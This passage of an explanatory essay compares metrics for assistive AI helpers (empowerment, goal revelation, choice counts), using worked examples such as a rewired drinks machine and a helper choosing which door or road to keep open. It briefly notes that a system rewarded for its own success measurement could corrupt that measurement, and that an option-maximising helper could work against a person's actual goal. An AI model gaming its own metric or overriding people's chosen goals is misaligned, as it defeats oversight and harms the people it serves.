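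Whether the scores that take less computation also fail depends on where the helper gets its data, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't discuss. If the helper simulates random actions, the switches produce many end states and the scores are high. If it watches a person who keeps trying the blocked doors and ignores the switches, the state never changes, so discrete choice is 1 and entropic choice is 0 bits. If the doors work and it watches people with all four goals, discrete choice is 4 and entropic choice is 2 bits. Scoring actual behaviour often makes these measures worse because it penalises settled habits, but here it excludes control that nobody wants. That would no longer hold if the person got bored and started playing with the switches.

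### The rewired interface

Goal revelation also doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise jams. Someone then swaps the wires so that each button delivers the other drink. If customers keep pressing the button for the drink they want, an observer who knows about the swap can tell what each customer wanted as easily as before, but no customer gets it.

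Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that any such relabelling leaves goal revelation unchanged. The table shows the other scores for their example, assuming half the customers want each drink.

| Measure | Correct wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 3 | 3 |
| Entropic choice | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
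| Chance of getting the drink one wants | 90% | 0% |

Counts and entropies can't detect the swap because they depend only on how many outcomes there are and how likely each one is. Without randomness, entropic choice and goal revelation are almost the same thing. If each goal leads to its own end state and an observer doesn't know the goal, the entropy of the end state equals the information that state reveals about the goal. Entropic choice therefore can't detect the swap either, even in a deterministic world, where it otherwise works well.

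The swapped buttons matter less if customers can learn. After one or two wrong drinks, most people would try the other button, and the machine would then serve them as well as the original. The harm lasts only if people can't tell what went wrong, get only one try, or find the wiring changed again each time they adapt. Frequent random changes would lower empowerment and goal revelation, because the buttons would no longer predict the drink, but discrete and entropic choice would stay the same. For a helper that relies on empowerment, the danger is therefore greatest with one-off decisions and with people who struggle to notice or correct a mistake.

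### How often the scores agree

Neither failure can occur in the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, because every outcome is a possible goal and nobody has rewired anything. Even so, the scores often rank different states highest out of 50. Goal revelation equals effective empowerment in these environments, so its top state is the same as empowerment's in the 57.8% of them mentioned earlier. Its top state is the same as that of the lower bound based on individual power in 41.8%.

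Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that somewhat understates the agreement, since two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The state with the highest lower bound is also, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation is at the 98th percentile for empowerment. In generic environments, a helper that maximises the wrong score would usually still end up in a state that does well on the others.

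Empowerment and goal revelation agree less often as environments get larger. They rank a random pair of states in the same order about 93% of the time with three outcomes and four actions, and 85% with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments have far more outcomes and actions, and they contain many things nobody cares about, so agreement there could be much worse.

In these simulations, the path reveals only 0.50 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five goals. Another 1.69 bits are lost to noise in the outcomes, and the remaining 0.14 are lost because two goals sometimes call for the same action. This second loss can be severe in other settings. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching a person can reveal at most 1 bit about their goal, even without noise.

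### Checking whether people succeed

A designer who can find out what users were trying to do has a more direct option. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a second lower bound on goal revelation that uses only two statistics from records of use. One is $p$, the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing. The other is $q$, the share in which they would attain a randomly chosen goal by accident. Then

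$$I(G;\xi) \;\ge\; p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If people succeed 80% of the time and would succeed 20% of the time by chance, the bound is 1.2 bits. It is zero when people do no better than chance.

The bound is also positive when people do worse than chance. If they never attain their goal and chance would give 25%, the bound is 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is informative too. A designer therefore has to check that $p$ is above $q$, and the two percentages are then arguably more useful than the bound. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor a system but not to train one, since rewarding a system for its own measurement would create an incentive to corrupt that measurement.

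### One person's actual goal

All the guarantees about reward concern many goals, either on average over evenly spread rewards or for most rearrangements of a reward function. A person usually has one goal at a time, and pursuing it often means giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family deciding to have a child. They will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child.

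Maximising an average is still sensible in some situations. A helper that holds doors in a public building serves thousands of people with different goals, so helping most of them is close to the best it can do without asking. The same is true of a helper that serves one person for years, if that person's goals keep changing and no single goal matters much more than the rest. Maximising an average is least appropriate for a rare decision with high stakes. Suppose a helper can keep open either the road to the hospital or the roads to nine shops, and the person is equally likely to need any of the ten places. Keeping the roads to the shops open gives a 90% chance of success. But if missing a shop counts as a loss of 1 and missing the hospital as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10 with the roads to the shops open and 0.9 with the road to the hospital open.

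A little evidence about the goal can also outweigh a larger number of options. Suppose the agent is between the two doors again, and a helper can hold only one of them open. If the agent is equally likely to want each of the three rooms, the helper should open the door on the right, because there is a two in three chance that the agent wants the kitchen or the garden. Now suppose the agent is carrying a book, and that an agent who wants the library is four times as likely to carry one as an agent who wants either of the other rooms. The chance that it wants the library rises from one third to two thirds, so the helper should open the door on the left. A helper trained to maximize the number of reachable rooms would still open the door on the right.
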